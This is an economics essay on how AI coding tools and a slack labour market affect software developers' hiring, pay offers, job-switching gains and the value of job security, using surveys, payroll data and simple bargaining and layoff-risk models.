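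So far, fairly few job seekers seem to let AI submit applications for them. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (Fofanah, 2026) cites a survey of 500 American job seekers that the company Gdoc.io published in August 2026. In it, 36% used AI in their search, and one in five of those let it submit applications automatically. That is about 7% of the sample, or 36 people, though they could still account for a large share of applications if each sends hundreds. The survey wasn't specific to developers, who probably find such tools easier to set up.

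If firms were struggling to sort through applications, their job advertisements should stay open longer. Raymond and Dillon found no detectable change in how long advertisements stayed open after firms' Copilot contract reviews. This is only weak evidence that firms weren't struggling, because job seekers can send AI-written applications to any firm, whether or not it uses Copilot, and comparing firms would not reveal a slowdown that affected them all equally. Overwhelmed recruiters might also take advertisements down early, so advertisements could close sooner even as hiring became harder.

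AI might also compete with job seekers more directly, by doing work a firm would otherwise hire someone to do. Fofanah simulates an extreme version of this, in which AI systems apply for whole jobs alongside people. The simulated market has 300 people and, without AI, about 250 jobs. People find vacancies slowly, while the AI systems see every vacancy at once and apply to five firms per period.

In Fofanah's simulation, when AI costs 70% as much as a person, firms dismiss about 22 people in a typical run, and 94% of those people find work again at some point. But firms also fill many openings with AI, and on average 12 fewer people have jobs at the end than without AI. Even when Fofanah makes dismissals too expensive, five fewer people have jobs than without AI, solely because firms use AI to fill vacancies that people might have got.

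In the model, employment falls more when AI costs as much as a person. Firms then dismiss nobody, but almost 28 fewer people have jobs, because firms expand less without cheap AI and create fewer openings for people. At that price, cutting the number of applications each AI system sends from five to one lowers the rise in unemployment only from 9.2 percentage points to 8.5, so most of the damage comes from AI filling jobs rather than from the volume of applications.

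These numbers are not forecasts, because the simulation assumes that wages never change, that each AI system fills exactly one job, and that there are too few jobs for everyone even before AI is introduced. The results also depend heavily on the elasticity of demand. When AI costs 70% as much as a person, unemployment rises by 7.2 points if the elasticity is 1.5, but by less than one point if it is 4, because firms then expand enough to employ nearly as many people as before.

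## What has happened to developers' pay offers

Wages are fixed in Fofanah's simulation, but a real employer with many applicants can offer lower pay, or offer the same pay to fewer people. Payroll records suggest that American employers have mostly done the latter since 2022, although those records leave out some of the pay that matters most to developers.

### Four measures of pay

Claims about developers' pay may refer to current employees' earnings, advertised pay, offers to new hires, or total compensation, which adds bonuses and company shares to salary. These can move in different directions.

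Existing employees' pay changes slowly, because most employers review salaries about once a year and seldom cut them. According to ADP (2026), median base pay, which excludes bonuses, commissions, tips and other earnings, rose 3.1% in the information sector in the year to August 2026. It rose 3.2% in professional and business services, which includes software contractors. The figure for all private-sector workers was also 3.2%, and it rose to 3.3% by November, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). Inflation was higher by the autumn, so base pay was probably falling in real terms. These sectors employ many people who aren't developers, but nothing in the figures suggests that developers' pay is collapsing or soaring.

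Advertised pay is the range an employer lists in a job posting, and its average depends heavily on which jobs firms advertise. If senior technology postings had always offered $170,000, mid-level ones $130,000 and entry-level ones $90,000 from 2019 to 2025, the 9-point rise in the senior share of postings over those years would still have raised average advertised pay by about $4,100. An unchanged salary can also be a worse offer if the employer asks for more experience, as many software employers did in 2023.

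The pay that new hires accept is the best guide to current market pay. ADP tracks the starting pay of people who joined an employer in the past three months. *Pay trends to watch in 2026* (Richardson and Wang, 2026) reports that the median stayed at about $18 an hour for a year and a half, then rose to $19 in January 2026. But most of these people do very different work from developers. The rise also came mainly from faster hiring in construction and finance, which pay more, so offers for the same job may not have improved.

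Total compensation can be much higher than salary. Exceeds AI's *Software Engineer Salary*, a guide from a company that sells software for tracking AI use, gives American software developers' median wage as $133,080, based on Bureau of Labor Statistics data. It puts their median total compensation at $191,000, based on data from Levels.fyi, a website that collects pay figures for technology jobs. Hakia, another careers guide, points out that Levels.fyi's data lean towards engineers at major technology companies, so bonuses and shares explain only part of the $58,000 difference. Hakia estimates that a junior engineer's total compensation is 10% to 15% above base salary, while share grants can double or triple the base of a very senior engineer at one of the largest companies. A change in share grants therefore matters far more to senior developers.

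Total compensation also moves with the stock market. Suppose a developer is offered a $150,000 salary and $80,000 a year in shares, valued at the price on the day of the offer. If the share price then halves, as Atlassian's did in early 2026, total compensation falls 17%, from $230,000 to $190,000, with no change in base pay.

Start-ups seem to be paying more to fewer people. According to Carta's *State of Startup Compensation H2 2025*, average headcount at start-ups in Series D, a late round of venture funding, fell 29% from its 2023 peak to 131 employees in 2025. Median pay has begun to grow across all job functions. Carta, whose platform start-ups use to manage shares and pay, reasons that a smaller team leaves more money for each person. That is plausible, but the median would also rise if start-ups had mainly stopped hiring beginners.

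### Base pay and AI exposure

Lower demand for workers exposed to AI could reduce their pay as well as their employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found in ADP payroll records that the growth of inflation-adjusted base pay differed little between more and less exposed occupations, at any age, although young workers' employment had diverged sharply. They conclude that firms have adjusted employment rather than base pay.

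When a firm stops hiring beginners, the young workers who remain have more experience and higher salaries, so their average pay rises, which can hide a pay cut. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore looked separately at people who stayed with the same firm and at new hires. Among those who stayed, real base pay grew more slowly in jobs more exposed to AI, for both young and older workers. Starting pay had no obvious relationship with exposure among young new hires, but it rose modestly faster for older hires in exposed jobs. All these differences were small compared with the gap in employment.

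Starting pay rose for older hires, but they may not be getting a better deal. Raymond and Dillon found that firms became choosier about experienced engineers after their contract reviews. If the same happened elsewhere, some of the increase was the usual pay for a more experienced engineer.

Young developers are a slight exception to the flat trend in pay. After ChatGPT's release, base pay grew somewhat faster for developers aged 22 to 25 than for older ones, even though the younger group lost the most jobs. The difference had shrunk by mid-2026. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that firms may have cut hiring mainly among lower-paid engineers, which would raise the average. If a firm hires five young developers at $80,000 and five at $120,000, and then drops three of the lower-paid jobs, average starting pay rises from $100,000 to about $109,000 even though no one gets a raise.

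They also mention a fall in the supply of young developers, which would both raise pay and reduce hiring. That seems less likely, given high unemployment among recent computing graduates.

### What the payroll finding misses

Base pay excludes bonuses, overtime, commissions, tips and shares. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that these are largest in the highly paid occupations most exposed to AI, so pay could have adjusted in ways that base pay doesn't show. For example, if a senior engineer has a salary of $200,000 and shares worth another $200,000 a year, cutting the next share grant by a third would reduce total compensation by 17% without changing base pay.

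Payroll records also include only accepted offers, so a graduate who gets no offer doesn't lower the average. If employment of young developers falls by 20% and the average pay of those who remain rises by 4%, the group's total pay falls by about 17%. For someone deciding whether to study computer science, that total may be more informative than the average salary of those who have jobs.

Pay data also leave out the offers that candidates reject. In a ZipRecruiter survey of American employers in all industries, 39.7% had seen candidates turn down offers because of low pay, and a third had failed to hire because candidates wanted more than the firm could afford. Accepted pay is therefore probably higher than the average offer, and it could hold steady even if offers got worse.

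### How bargaining sets pay

A standard model of unemployment treats pay as a bargain between a firm and a job seeker. Both lose something if they fail to agree, because the worker stays unemployed and the firm must keep searching. The pay they settle on is

w = (1 − β)b + β(p + cθ).

Here w is pay, b is the worker's income when unemployed, and p is the value of what the worker produces. The cost to the firm of keeping a vacancy open is c, and θ is the number of vacancies per job seeker. The worker's bargaining share, β, runs from 0 to 1. If β is 0, the firm pays only b, just enough for the worker to take the job. Pay depends on cθ because replacing a candidate takes longer when θ is high, so the candidate can demand part of the cost the firm avoids by hiring them.

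The table gives some results with β = 0.5, b = 60 and c = 20. The pay figures could be in thousands of dollars a year.

| Situation | θ | p | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tight market | 1 | 100 | 90 |
| Slack market | 0.5 | 100 | 85 |
| Slack market, AI makes the worker more productive | 0.5 | 110 | 90 |
| Slack market, AI does some of the worker's job more cheaply | 0.5 | 90 | 80 |

Halving the number of vacancies per job seeker lowers pay by less than 6%, so a market can become much harder for job seekers without a large fall in salaries. Pay can also stay steady because two effects cancel out. In the third row, the weak market lowers pay by 5 and AI raises it by 5, so a payroll series shows no change.

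These examples hold θ fixed. In the full model, θ rises with p because firms open more vacancies when workers produce more, and this raises pay further. When the value of workers' output falls, firms open fewer vacancies, which lowers pay further.

Whether AI raises or lowers a developer's pay depends on which tasks it takes over. Brynjolfsson and colleagues draw on work by Autor and Thompson, who treat a job as a set of tasks, some of which need expertise. If AI takes over the easy tasks, such as writing standard forms, the remaining work needs more skill and fewer people can do it, so employment may fall while pay rises. If AI takes over the expert tasks, more people can do the remaining work and pay may fall. Both could be happening to developers at once, which would leave average pay roughly unchanged.

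Brynjolfsson and colleagues' other explanation is that wages are sticky, meaning that firms are slow to change them even when the market changes. As a result, a modest fall in a beginner's value can lead a firm to make no offer instead of a lower one. In a slack market, a beginner who produces 88 would settle for 79 under the formula, and the firm would gain 9 by hiring them. But if the firm won't pay new hires less than its usual 90, it would lose 2, so it doesn't hire the beginner.

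Sticky wages would explain why hiring fell and base pay didn't, but they don't help identify the cause. Firms would respond the same way whether AI, interest rates or an overstretched budget had made beginners less profitable. If this explanation is right, real pay should eventually fall as inflation erodes salaries that firms are reluctant to cut.

### The gain from changing jobs

Workers who change jobs usually get larger raises than those who stay, and the gap is a useful sign of how hard employers are competing for staff. In ADP's data for all occupations, the median raise for job changers peaked at 16.4% in June 2022, according to Fortune (2023). The gap between changers and stayers was 8.4 percentage points in April 2022 and had fallen below 2 points by January 2026, Money reported. On a salary of $133,000, the gap would be worth an extra $11,200 in the first year at the April 2022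 level and $2,500 at the January 2026 level.

ADP changed its method in August 2026 and began to publish base pay alongside gross pay, so the table separates the series.

| Year to | Series | Job changers | Job stayers | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Older series | 9% | 5.9% | 3.1 |
| January 2026 | Older series | 6.4% | 4.5% | 1.9 |
| July 2026 | Older series | 7.0% | 4.4% | 2.5 |
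| August 2026 | New series, gross pay | 7.3% | 4.4% | 2.9 |
| August 2026 | New series, base pay | 4.7% | 3.0% | 1.7 |
| November 2026 | New series, base pay | 4.8% | 3.0% | 1.8 |

(The July gap is 2.5 rather than 2.6 because ADP calculated it before rounding.)

Under the new method, raises for job changers fell from 7.5% in July to 7.3% in August. The 7.0% figure for July uses the old method, so it isn't comparable with August's. The last row comes from *A dismal job market means Americans are stuck with only one option* (Pringle, 2026). With inflation at 3.7%, a 4.8% raise increases real pay by about 1%, while a 3% raise reduces it by 0.7%.

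The gap between people who change jobs and those who stay is larger for gross pay than for base pay. Bonuses may explain some of this, including signing bonuses, which raise pay for only one year. Developers comparing offers should distinguish a one-off payment from a higher salary.

These figures also overstate the gain from changing jobs. People tend to move only when they find a better offer, so someone who switched at random would probably gain less. ADP compares people's pay twelve months apart, which leaves out anyone who has left a job and not yet found another. It also has pay data for both jobs only when both employers are ADP clients.

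These releases don't report developers separately, and the gain from changing jobs varies a lot by industry. In *Does it still pay to switch jobs?*, ADP's chief economist, Richardson, found that in July the largest raises for job changers were in goods-producing industries, with white-collar workers close behind. The typical worker who changed employers in leisure and hospitality took a pay cut. Richardson adds that a longer search makes moving harder just as the reward shrinks. A developer who spends three months of evenings preparing for interviews may reasonably decide that a 2% gain isn't worth it.

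### Negotiation and pay cuts

Each quarter, ZipRecruiter surveys more than 1,500 Americans who started a job in the previous six months. In the last quarter of 2025, 56.4% were paid more than in their previous job, 16.3% were paid about the same, and 27.3% were paid less, up from 24.5% a quarter earlier. The share who received a signing bonus fell from 21.7% to 15.4%. The survey covers every occupation, so the figures for developers could be quite different.

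Nearly two-thirds of the people who took a pay cut said they did so because they were unemployed and needed work. Fortune (2026) reported that many of them had been out of work for a long time, which can lower b in the bargaining formula. If someone's benefits run out and b drops from 60 to 50, pay in the slack market falls from 85 to 80 for the same job at the same firm. People who moved for higher pay had a median of two offers, compared with one for those who took a cut.

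Only 30.4% of new hires negotiated their offer, compared with 49% a year earlier. But the share varies a lot from quarter to quarter. According to ZipRecruiter, it rose from 31% in the first quarter of 2025 to 42% in the second, then fell again, so the year-on-year drop may not reflect a collapse in bargaining power.

Success rates moved in the opposite direction. Among those who negotiated, 73% got higher pay in the first quarter, 48% in the second and 69% in the fourth. Multiplying these rates by the share who negotiated shows that 23%, 20% and 21% of all new hires negotiated higher pay, or about one in five each quarter, regardless of how many tried. One possible reason is that people with strong prospects negotiate in any market, while others negotiate only when they feel confident.

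This weakens the case made by ZipRecruiter's career expert, who concludes from the survey that negotiating is always worthwhile because 90% of those who tried got something. The people who tried may have had more to bargain with. The survey also includes only people who ended up with a job, so it misses anyone whose offer the employer withdrew after they asked for more.

The average new hire in the second quarter of 2026 had sent 16 applications, searched for five weeks and received two offers, according to *ZipRecruiter’s New Hire Survey 2026 Q2* (Bachaud). That is a tolerable market for those who found work, but the survey leaves out everyone still looking.

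### Pay premiums for AI skills

Some specialists who build AI systems, such as those Meta has spent heavily to recruit, earn far more than other engineers. But building AI systems is a different and much rarer skill than using Claude Code well, so their pay is weak evidence of how much an ordinary developer would gain by learning to use a coding agent.

Even among ordinary developers, a simple comparison of pay can exaggerate what AI skills are worth. Suppose developers who list AI skills earn $160,000 on average and others earn $130,000, a premium of 23%. If the same two groups earned $150,000 and $125,000 before any of them learned to use AI, the premium was already 20%. The first group's pay has since grown by less than 3 percentage points more than the second's. The rest of the premium reflects other differences between the groups, such as experience or how quickly they learn new tools.

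Engineers with AI skills may also appear to earn a premium partly because of where they work. AI companies received roughly 40% of the money invested in start-ups on Carta's platform in 2025, and 54% in early 2026. A well-funded company can pay all its engineers well, including those whose AI skills are unremarkable. Comparing engineers in the same job at the same firm would remove much of this effect.

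One claim to be careful with comes from Exceeds AI, which markets its software as a way to document results that support promotions and raises of $50,000 or more. It reports that one customer became 18% more productive after refining its team's use of AI tools. In the slack-market example, producing 18% more would raise pay from 85 to 94, or by about 11%. That is roughly $14,000 on the median developer's wage, whereas $50,000 would be a 38% raise. Most of a $50,000 raise would have to come from the promotion or from moving to a better-paying company.

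A premium also depends on the skill staying scarce. If nearly every applicant can work with a coding agent, the skill becomes a condition of getting the job, and an employer has no reason to pay extra for it, even if the tool makes all the applicants more productive.

The most convincing evidence would come from a firm that offered AI training to randomly chosen developers and then followed their pay for a few years, including any raises they got by changing jobs. Without random selection, raises that came from ambition could be wrongly attributed to AI skills, even in a study that tracks the same people over time, because developers who are about to seek a promotion have a good reason to learn the newest tools first.

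## What job security is worth in tight and slack markets

If two jobs pay the same salary, the one with the lower risk of layoff is worth more to a developer. The difference is small if a laid-off developer could find a similar job within a few weeks, and large if the search would take half a year and end in a pay cut. Economists mostly agree on this, but they disagree about whether employers with a higher risk of layoffs pay more to compensate.

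### The case that risky jobs pay more

A compensating differential is extra pay that makes up for an unpleasant or risky feature of a job. The idea goes back to Adam Smith, who argued that wages vary with how constant the work is (*The Wealth of Nations*, 1776, in the section "Inequalities Arising from the Nature of the Employments Themselves"). A mason couldn't work in hard frost, while most manufacturing workers could count on work almost every day. If a mason works 200 days a year and a factory worker 250, the mason has to earn 25% more per day to earn the same income over the year.

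The same reasoning applies to layoffs. Suppose two software firms offer otherwise identical jobs at $150,000, but one lays people off far more often. Developers who can choose will apply to the safer firm, so the riskier one has to raise its pay until it can fill its jobs. The developers who mind the risk least will accept the smallest raise. The pay premium therefore depends on how much the last developer the firm needs to hire dislikes the risk, which may be less than the average developer does.

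This argument assumes that developers know which firm is riskier and could get a job at the safer one. The second assumption often fails in a slack market, where a developer may have only one offer and be choosing between that job and unemployment.

### The case that secure jobs pay more as well

Pinheiro and Visschers's *Unemployment Risk and Wage Differentials* (2013) presents a model in which secure jobs can also pay better. All workers are equally productive, and firms differ only in how often they lay people off. Both employed and unemployed workers receive job offers one at a time and at random, and they accept any offer that raises their expected lifetime income.

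To move from a firm with yearly layoff risk d₁ to one with a higher risk d₂, a worker needs a raise of

w₂ − w₁ = (d₂ − d₁)(V − V₀).

Here V is the lifetime income the worker can expect with their present job, and V₀ is what they could expect if they were unemployed. A layoff therefore costs the worker V − V₀, and the required raise is the extra layoff risk multiplied by that cost.

The value of security depends on how good the job is. At the reservation wage, the lowest pay a person would accept, a job is no better than unemployment, so losing it leaves the worker no worse off. An unemployed worker will therefore accept the same minimum pay from a risky firm as from a safe one, and the risky firm can recruit without paying a premium. The value of security rises with pay at an increasing rate, because well-paid workers get few better offers and expect to stay longer.

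Safe firms also gain more from paying well. Suppose a safe firm lays off 4% of its developers each year, a risky firm lays off 10%, and each loses another 10% to rivals. Both then raise pay enough to halve their losses to rivals. At the safe firm, total departures fall from 14% to 9% a year, and the average job lengthens by 56%, from 7.1 years to 11.1. At the risky firm, departures fall from 20% to 15%, and the average job lengthens by 33%, from 5 years to 6.7. The risky firm gets less for its money because it later lays off many of the people it paid to keep.

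A safe firm can also match the overall appeal of a risky job at a lower salary, so it makes more profit per worker and can better afford a raise. Pinheiro and Visschers show that safer firms therefore always offer jobs at least as good overall as those at riskier firms.

A job that is better overall could still pay less, because security is part of its value. In the model, competition for staff pushes pay up at safer firms, while the security they offer lets them pay less. The effect of competition is always stronger at the bottom of the market, where the riskiest firm pays the lowest wage. Further up, some workers may take a pay cut to move to a safer firm, but only if very safe firms are scarce and employed workers seldom get outside offers. If outside offers are frequent enough, pay rises with security throughout the market.

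In the model, pay cuts in exchange for security are more likely when competition for staff is weak. Workers then take longer to get back to a good job after a layoff, so they value security more, and firms don't have to bid as hard to keep them. This result is unexpected because trading pay for security looks like the healthy competition Smith had in mind.

### What a safer job is worth to one developer

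The formula can put a rough price on job security, shown here with illustrative numbers. A developer earns $150,000 a year, would get unemployment benefits at a rate of $25,000 a year, and is choosing between employers with yearly layoff risks of 10% and 4%. In the tight market, a laid-off developer finds an equally good job after three months. In the slack market, the search takes six months and the new job pays 10% less for three years.

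| | Tight market | Slack market |
|---|---|---|
| Income lost during the search | $125,000 × 3/12 = $31,250 | $125,000 × 6/12 = $62,500 |
| Income lost in the next job | $0 | $15,000 × 3 = $45,000 |
| Total cost of a layoff | $31,250 | $107,500 |
| Value of 6 points less risk, per year | $1,875 | $6,450 |
| Share of salary | 1.25% | 4.3% |

The riskier job is worth taking only if it pays at least $1,875 more in the tight market, or at least $6,450 more in the slack one. In ADP's latest data, people who changed jobs got raises 1.8 percentage points larger than people who stayed, a difference of $2,700 on this salary. That would justify the extra risk in the tight market, but it is less than half of what the developer would need in the slack one.

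The later pay cut adds $2,700 to the value of the safer job, on top of the $1,875 added by doubling the length of the search. Six months may also be too long for a typical search. At the earlier rough estimate of 3.5 months for software engineers, the safer job is worth about $4,900 a year if the pay cut still follows and $2,200 if it doesn't. A developer replacing these illustrative figures with their own would therefore improve the estimate most by working out what their next job would pay.

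Pinheiro and Visschers's model explains why the tight case can ignore later pay. If employed workers get outside offers almost continuously, the cost of losing a job at the safest firm becomes

(p − b)/(r + λ + d),

where p is the value of what a worker produces (which pay approaches in this case), b is benefits, r is the interest rate, λ is the number of job offers an unemployed worker gets in a year, and d is the firm's layoff risk. With p = $150,000, b = $25,000, r = 2%, d = 4% and four offers a year, or one every three months, the cost is about $30,800, close to the $31,250 in the table. A laid-off worker can take the first job that comes along and quickly trade up, so only the time out of work costs much. When outside offers are rare, the worker may be stuck in the worse job for years.

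### What the calculation leaves out

The sum treats a 6% chance of losing $107,500 as equivalent to a certain loss of $6,450. Most people would pay more than that to avoid the risk. Carpenter, Matthews and Robbett (2017), in *Compensating differentials in experimental labor markets*, use a common approximation in which a worker values an uncertain income at

average income − ½rσ².

In this formula, r measures how much the worker dislikes risk, and σ² is the variance, a measure of how widely income could vary. If a layoff has probability d and costs L, the variance is d(1 − d)L². If r is 2 divided by the annual salary, another illustrative value, the value of the safer job rises from $1,875 to about $2,200 in the tight market and from $6,450 to about $10,400 in the slack one. The adjustment is much larger in the slack market because it grows with the square of the loss.

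Savings reduce this extra cost, since someone who can cover six months of bills doesn't have to take the first offer. *Job Security after Displacement and the Role of Cash-on-Hand* (Tinbergen Institute, 2026) suggests that cash also affects which job people find next. In the Netherlands, the chance of having a permanent contract fell by about a fifth in the year after a job loss and was still lower five years later. Workers who qualified for a lump-sum payment lost less security and less pay, and the effect was larger among those short of money. Losing a secure job is therefore more expensive than the table shows, because the table leaves out the risk of being laid off again.

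Severance can matter even more. A payment of $40,000 would exceed the cost of a layoff in the tight market. In the slack market, it would lower the value of the safer job from $6,450 to $4,050. Severance like Meta's, at nearly $150,000 a person, would more than cover the slack-market loss. Developers therefore have reason to ask about severance as well as layoffs. A generous package can make a risky job a reasonable choice, though a start-up that runs out of money may be unable to pay it.

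For a foreign developer whose visa depends on the job, the most serious consequence of a layoff may be having to leave the country. Holders of the American H-1B visa generally have up to 60 days after a layoff to find another sponsor or change their immigration status. If the chance of finding work is the same every month and the average search lasts three months, 44% of people are still looking after two months. If the average search lasts six months, 69% are. For these developers, job security could easily be worth several times the figures in the table.

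Skills also become outdated during a long search, particularly while coding tools are changing quickly. If the 10% pay cut lasted five years instead of three, the safer job would be worth $8,250 a year in the slack market. But skills can become outdated in a secure job too. A developer who spends ten years maintaining an old system may be unlikely to lose that job but could have great trouble finding another.

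Moving to a safer employer can be risky, because new hires often face a higher risk of layoff than long-serving colleagues. In Pinheiro and Visschers's model, this pattern arises only because people at risky firms seldom stay long, so moving to a safe firm reduces risk at once. But the move may help much less at first if the new firm dismisses its newest staff first or is still finding out whether a new hire suits the job. If the safer firm lays off 8% of newcomers in their first year, for example, the developer's risk falls by only two percentage points that year, which is worth $2,150 in the slack market.

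The gap between two firms' past layoff rates also overstates how much a worker's own risk changes by moving between them. Lehner, Talesara and Wickard (2025), in *Worker Beliefs about Layoff Risk*, followed Austrian workers who moved directly from one employer to another. Those who joined a firm whose past layoff rate was one percentage point higher than their old firm's became only 0.18 points more likely to be laid off. Layoff rates partly reflect who works at a firm, and they change over time. If the 10% and 4% were two firms' past layoff rates, the developer's own risk might differ by only about 1.1 points, and the safer job would be worth about $1,200 a year in the slack market. The Austrian figures count the end of a temporary contract as a layoff if unemployment follows, so the ratio may not apply to American developers.

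Finally, the table assumes the same layoff risks in both markets. Meeuwis, Papanikolaou and Schmidt (2026) found in American administrative data that workers' earnings depend more on how well their own firm is doing in bad times, especially among lower-paid workers close to losing their jobs. In their model, firms partly protect workers from setbacks, but less so when the labour market is slack. If a weak market raised the layoff risk from 10% to 14% in the riskier job and from 4% to 5% in the safer one, the safer job's extra security would be worth $9,675 a year.

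### A labour market in the laboratory

Carpenter and colleagues tested the older theory by creating small labour markets in which firms differed only in risk. They divided 90 students into 15 markets, each with two managers and four workers. In each of 15 periods, the managers set the pay per correct answer, and the workers chose a firm and then had a minute to solve addition problems. At the risky firm, each worker had a 25% chance of losing all their pay for the period. Workers could also choose self-employment at a fixed 40 points per answer.

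The risky firm soon had to pay more in almost every session, and the gap lasted, as Smith would have expected. If the safe firm pays 60 points per answer, the risky one has to pay 80 to match it on average, because 0.75 × 80 = 60. The actual gaps were too small to make up for the lost pay, even though the market was very simple, everyone knew the odds, and nearly 90% of the workers were neutral towards risk or disliked it.

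The experiment also varied how easily workers could move between firms. Each worker lived near one firm and paid either 10 or 100 points a period to commute to the other. Workers commuted 43% of the time when it cost 10 points and 16% when it cost 100. The lower commuting cost reduced the premium by a quarter to a third of its full size.

This seems to be because workers sorted themselves by their attitude to risk. When commuting was cheap, workers who described themselves as cautious were less likely to choose the risky firm, so it could fill its jobs with people who needed less compensation for the risk. When commuting was expensive, attitudes to risk had no clear effect on where people worked. The evidence for sorting isn't entirely consistent, because another measure of risk-taking, a choice between lotteries, did not predict which firm workers chose.

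The experiment shows that Smith's mechanism can work under favourable conditions. Either firm could hire all four workers, so nobody had to accept a risky job because the safe ones were taken. A worker who lost a period's pay could also start the next period with the same prospects as before, so the experiment left out the lasting harm from a layoff that Pinheiro and Visschers's results depend on.

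### Why real wages rarely show the premium

Outside the laboratory, economists have often found no premium for insecure jobs, or found that secure jobs pay more. One reason is that the most able workers can get both pay and security. Suppose strong engineers can earn $200,000 in a risky job or $190,000 in a secure one, while weaker engineers can earn $140,000 or $130,000. Either group would earn $10,000 more by taking the risk. But if the strong engineers choose security and the weaker ones don't, secure jobs will pay $190,000 and risky ones $140,000.

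Carpenter and colleagues could measure a milder version of this error because they knew their workers' attitudes to risk and commuting costs. They estimated a premium of about 20% with that information and 14.5% without it. Using data on industries instead of firms caused a much larger error, more than doubling the estimate.

Differences in ability probably aren't the whole explanation. Pinheiro and Visschers note that support for compensating differentials remained weak in studies that followed the same workers over time, which removes the effect of any lasting difference between people. Their own explanation, that safe firms compete harder for staff, would apply even among equally able workers. Workers may also be unable to tell which firms are safe. Lehner and colleagues surveyed unemployed Austrians, and only 52% correctly said whether their old employer's layoff rate was above or below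 the median, about the share expected from guessing. A risky firm has little reason to pay extra for a risk that applicants can't see, and in the researchers' model this ignorance is enough to make risky firms pay less than safe ones.

Some evidence fits the older theory. *Firm Premia and Match Effects in Pay vs. Amenities* (Humlum, Rasmussen and Rose, 2025) found that higher-paying firms in Denmark had a higher risk of layoff, a faster pace and more stress, but also better perks and more flexibility. The trade-off between firms was small, however. A move to a job with 10% higher pay typically meant a 5% fall in the value of everything else about the job, and general differences between firms accounted for only 0.7 percentage points of that fall.

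Local unemployment can distort the estimates too. Bender and Mridha, in *The Effect of Local Area Unemployment on Compensating Wage Differentials*, studied pay for the risk of injury, using data on 42,429 workers in American cities from 1996 to 2001. When they ignored differences in unemployment, they found that pay was 0.26% higher for each additional injury a year per 100 full-time workers. When they let this premium vary with local unemployment, they estimated that it would be 0.57% in a city with no unemployment and would fall by about 0.07 percentage points for each percentage point of unemployment, reaching zero at about 8%.

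The 0.57% estimate is for a hypothetical city with zero unemployment. At the sample's average unemployment rate of 4.4%, the second method gives about 0.26%, the same as the first. Almost all the results lost statistical significance when Bender and Mridha adjusted for workers in the same city sharing one unemployment rate, though they consider that adjustment too strict.

Their explanation is still plausible for software. An employer has to pay extra for a bad feature of a job only if applicants can go elsewhere, and fewer of them can in a slack market. But a layoff, unlike an injury, does more harm when jobs are scarce, so the extra pay for insecurity need not shrink in the same way. In a slack market, developers may want more compensation for insecurity but be less able to get it.

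## How workers trade pay for security in practice

By the earlier calculation, a developer on $150,000 should be willing to give up about 1% of salary for a safer job in a tight market and about 4% in a slack one. The best evidence of whether people make this trade is what they do when a real job is at stake. Experiments with imaginary jobs are weaker evidence, but they can measure how much pay people would give up for security because the researcher controls the pay and conditions on offer. Opinion polls are weaker still, since people can say they would take a pay cut without having to take one.

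### Resignations since the hiring boom

Americans resign much less often than they did during the boom. In July 2026, 3.1 million people resigned, or 1.9% of all employees, according to official figures reviewed by the staffing firm 4 Corner Resources. The monthly rate peaked at about 3% in late 2021 and early 2022.

These figures cover all occupations. The government reports resignations by industry rather than occupation, so it has no rate for software engineers, who work in nearly every industry. But US hiring of software engineers has more than halved since 2022, so the number changing employers has almost certainly fallen too.

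Many people read the drop in resignations as a new taste for security. The trouble is that a worker can move to a new job only after getting an offer and accepting it. The share of workers who resign for a new job each month is roughly

q = λa,

where λ is the share who get an offer that month and a is the share of those who accept. If 10% get an offer and 30% of them accept, 3% resign. The rate falls to 1.9% if only 6.3% get an offer and they are as willing to move as before. It also falls to 1.9% if 10% still get an offer but only 19% of them accept. Only in the second case have workers become choosier, and even then they may be turning down low pay, not risk.

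The Federal Reserve Bank of New York surveys about 1,000 Americans on their job prospects every four months, and their answers suggest that offers have become scarcer. The share who had looked for work in the past four weeks barely changed, from 24.7% in July 2022 (ABA Banking Journal, 2023) to 24.9% in July 2026. But the average expected chance of getting an offer within four months fell over the same period from 21.1% (Garfinkle, 2023) to 18.0% (New York Fed, *SCE Labor Market Survey*).

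That is a fall of about 15%, roughly half the percentage fall in resignations. People may have underestimated how scarce offers had become, or they may have grown choosier. They also have less to gain from moving, because the raise from changing jobs is much smaller than it was in 2022. Payscale, which sells pay data, found that long-serving staff in software development earn 15% more than new hires. Some of that gap must reflect experience, but it gives developers a reason to stay that is unrelated to layoffs.

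New York Fed economists treat resignations as a sign of how strong the job market is. Their *Labor Market Tightness Index* combines the resignation rate with the number of vacancies per job seeker to summarise wage pressure.

### Searching more and moving less

*Essays on Job Search and Job Choice* (Papac, 2023) uses Britain's Labour Force Survey, which interviews the same people for up to five quarters in a row and has covered three recessions since 1992. When unemployment rose during their time in the survey, employed people became more likely to look for another job. Most of the increase came from people who feared losing their job or wanted a second one. Employed people were no more likely than before to look for better pay or conditions.

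People who were already looking also searched harder. Moves from one employer to another fall in recessions in both Britain and the United States, even though more workers are trying to move. This is good evidence that low resignations in a slump mostly reflect a lack of offers. Workers do seem to care more about security when unemployment is high, but they show it by searching more.

Because Papac follows the same people over time, the result isn't simply due to nervous workers making up a larger share of those who keep their jobs in a recession. However, the study covers all occupations and measures how much people search for jobs, not how much pay they would give up for security. The result also implies that laid-off developers face more competition from applicants who already have jobs.

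Americans now think they are slightly less likely to change employers, which is consistent with the resignation figures. The average expected chance of moving to a new employer was 11% in July 2022 and 10.6% a year later. By March 2026 it was 9.7%, the lowest since March 2021, according to the New York Fed. People without a college degree drove the latest decline, so it is probably weak evidence about developers.

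The freeze in job switching may be starting to ease. Tinsley and Bowley (2026), in *The Institute Employment Report*, found a recent increase in job switching using data from Bank of America customers' deposit accounts. KPMG's *Labor market holds steady* (2026) reports 1.1 openings per unemployed job seeker in July, up from 1.0 in the previous four months. If resignations rise as offers become easier to get, that will be further evidence that workers had been waiting for offers.

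### Reservation wages

The New York Fed also asks people for their reservation wage, the lowest pay they would accept for a new job. The table shows its July figures, taken from Fox Business' *American's minimum salary expectations surged in July amid labor shortage*, ABA Banking Journal, Liberty Street Economics' *An Update on the Reservation Wages in the SCE Labor Market Survey* (2024) and 4 Corner Resources, which took the latest figure from Business Insider.

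| Survey | Average reservation wage | Change |
|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | $64,226 | |
| July 2021 | $68,954 | +7.4% |
| July 2022 | $72,873 | +5.7% |
| July 2023 | $78,645 | +7.9% |
| July 2024 | $81,147 | +3.2% |
| July 2026 | $88,387 | +4.4% a year |

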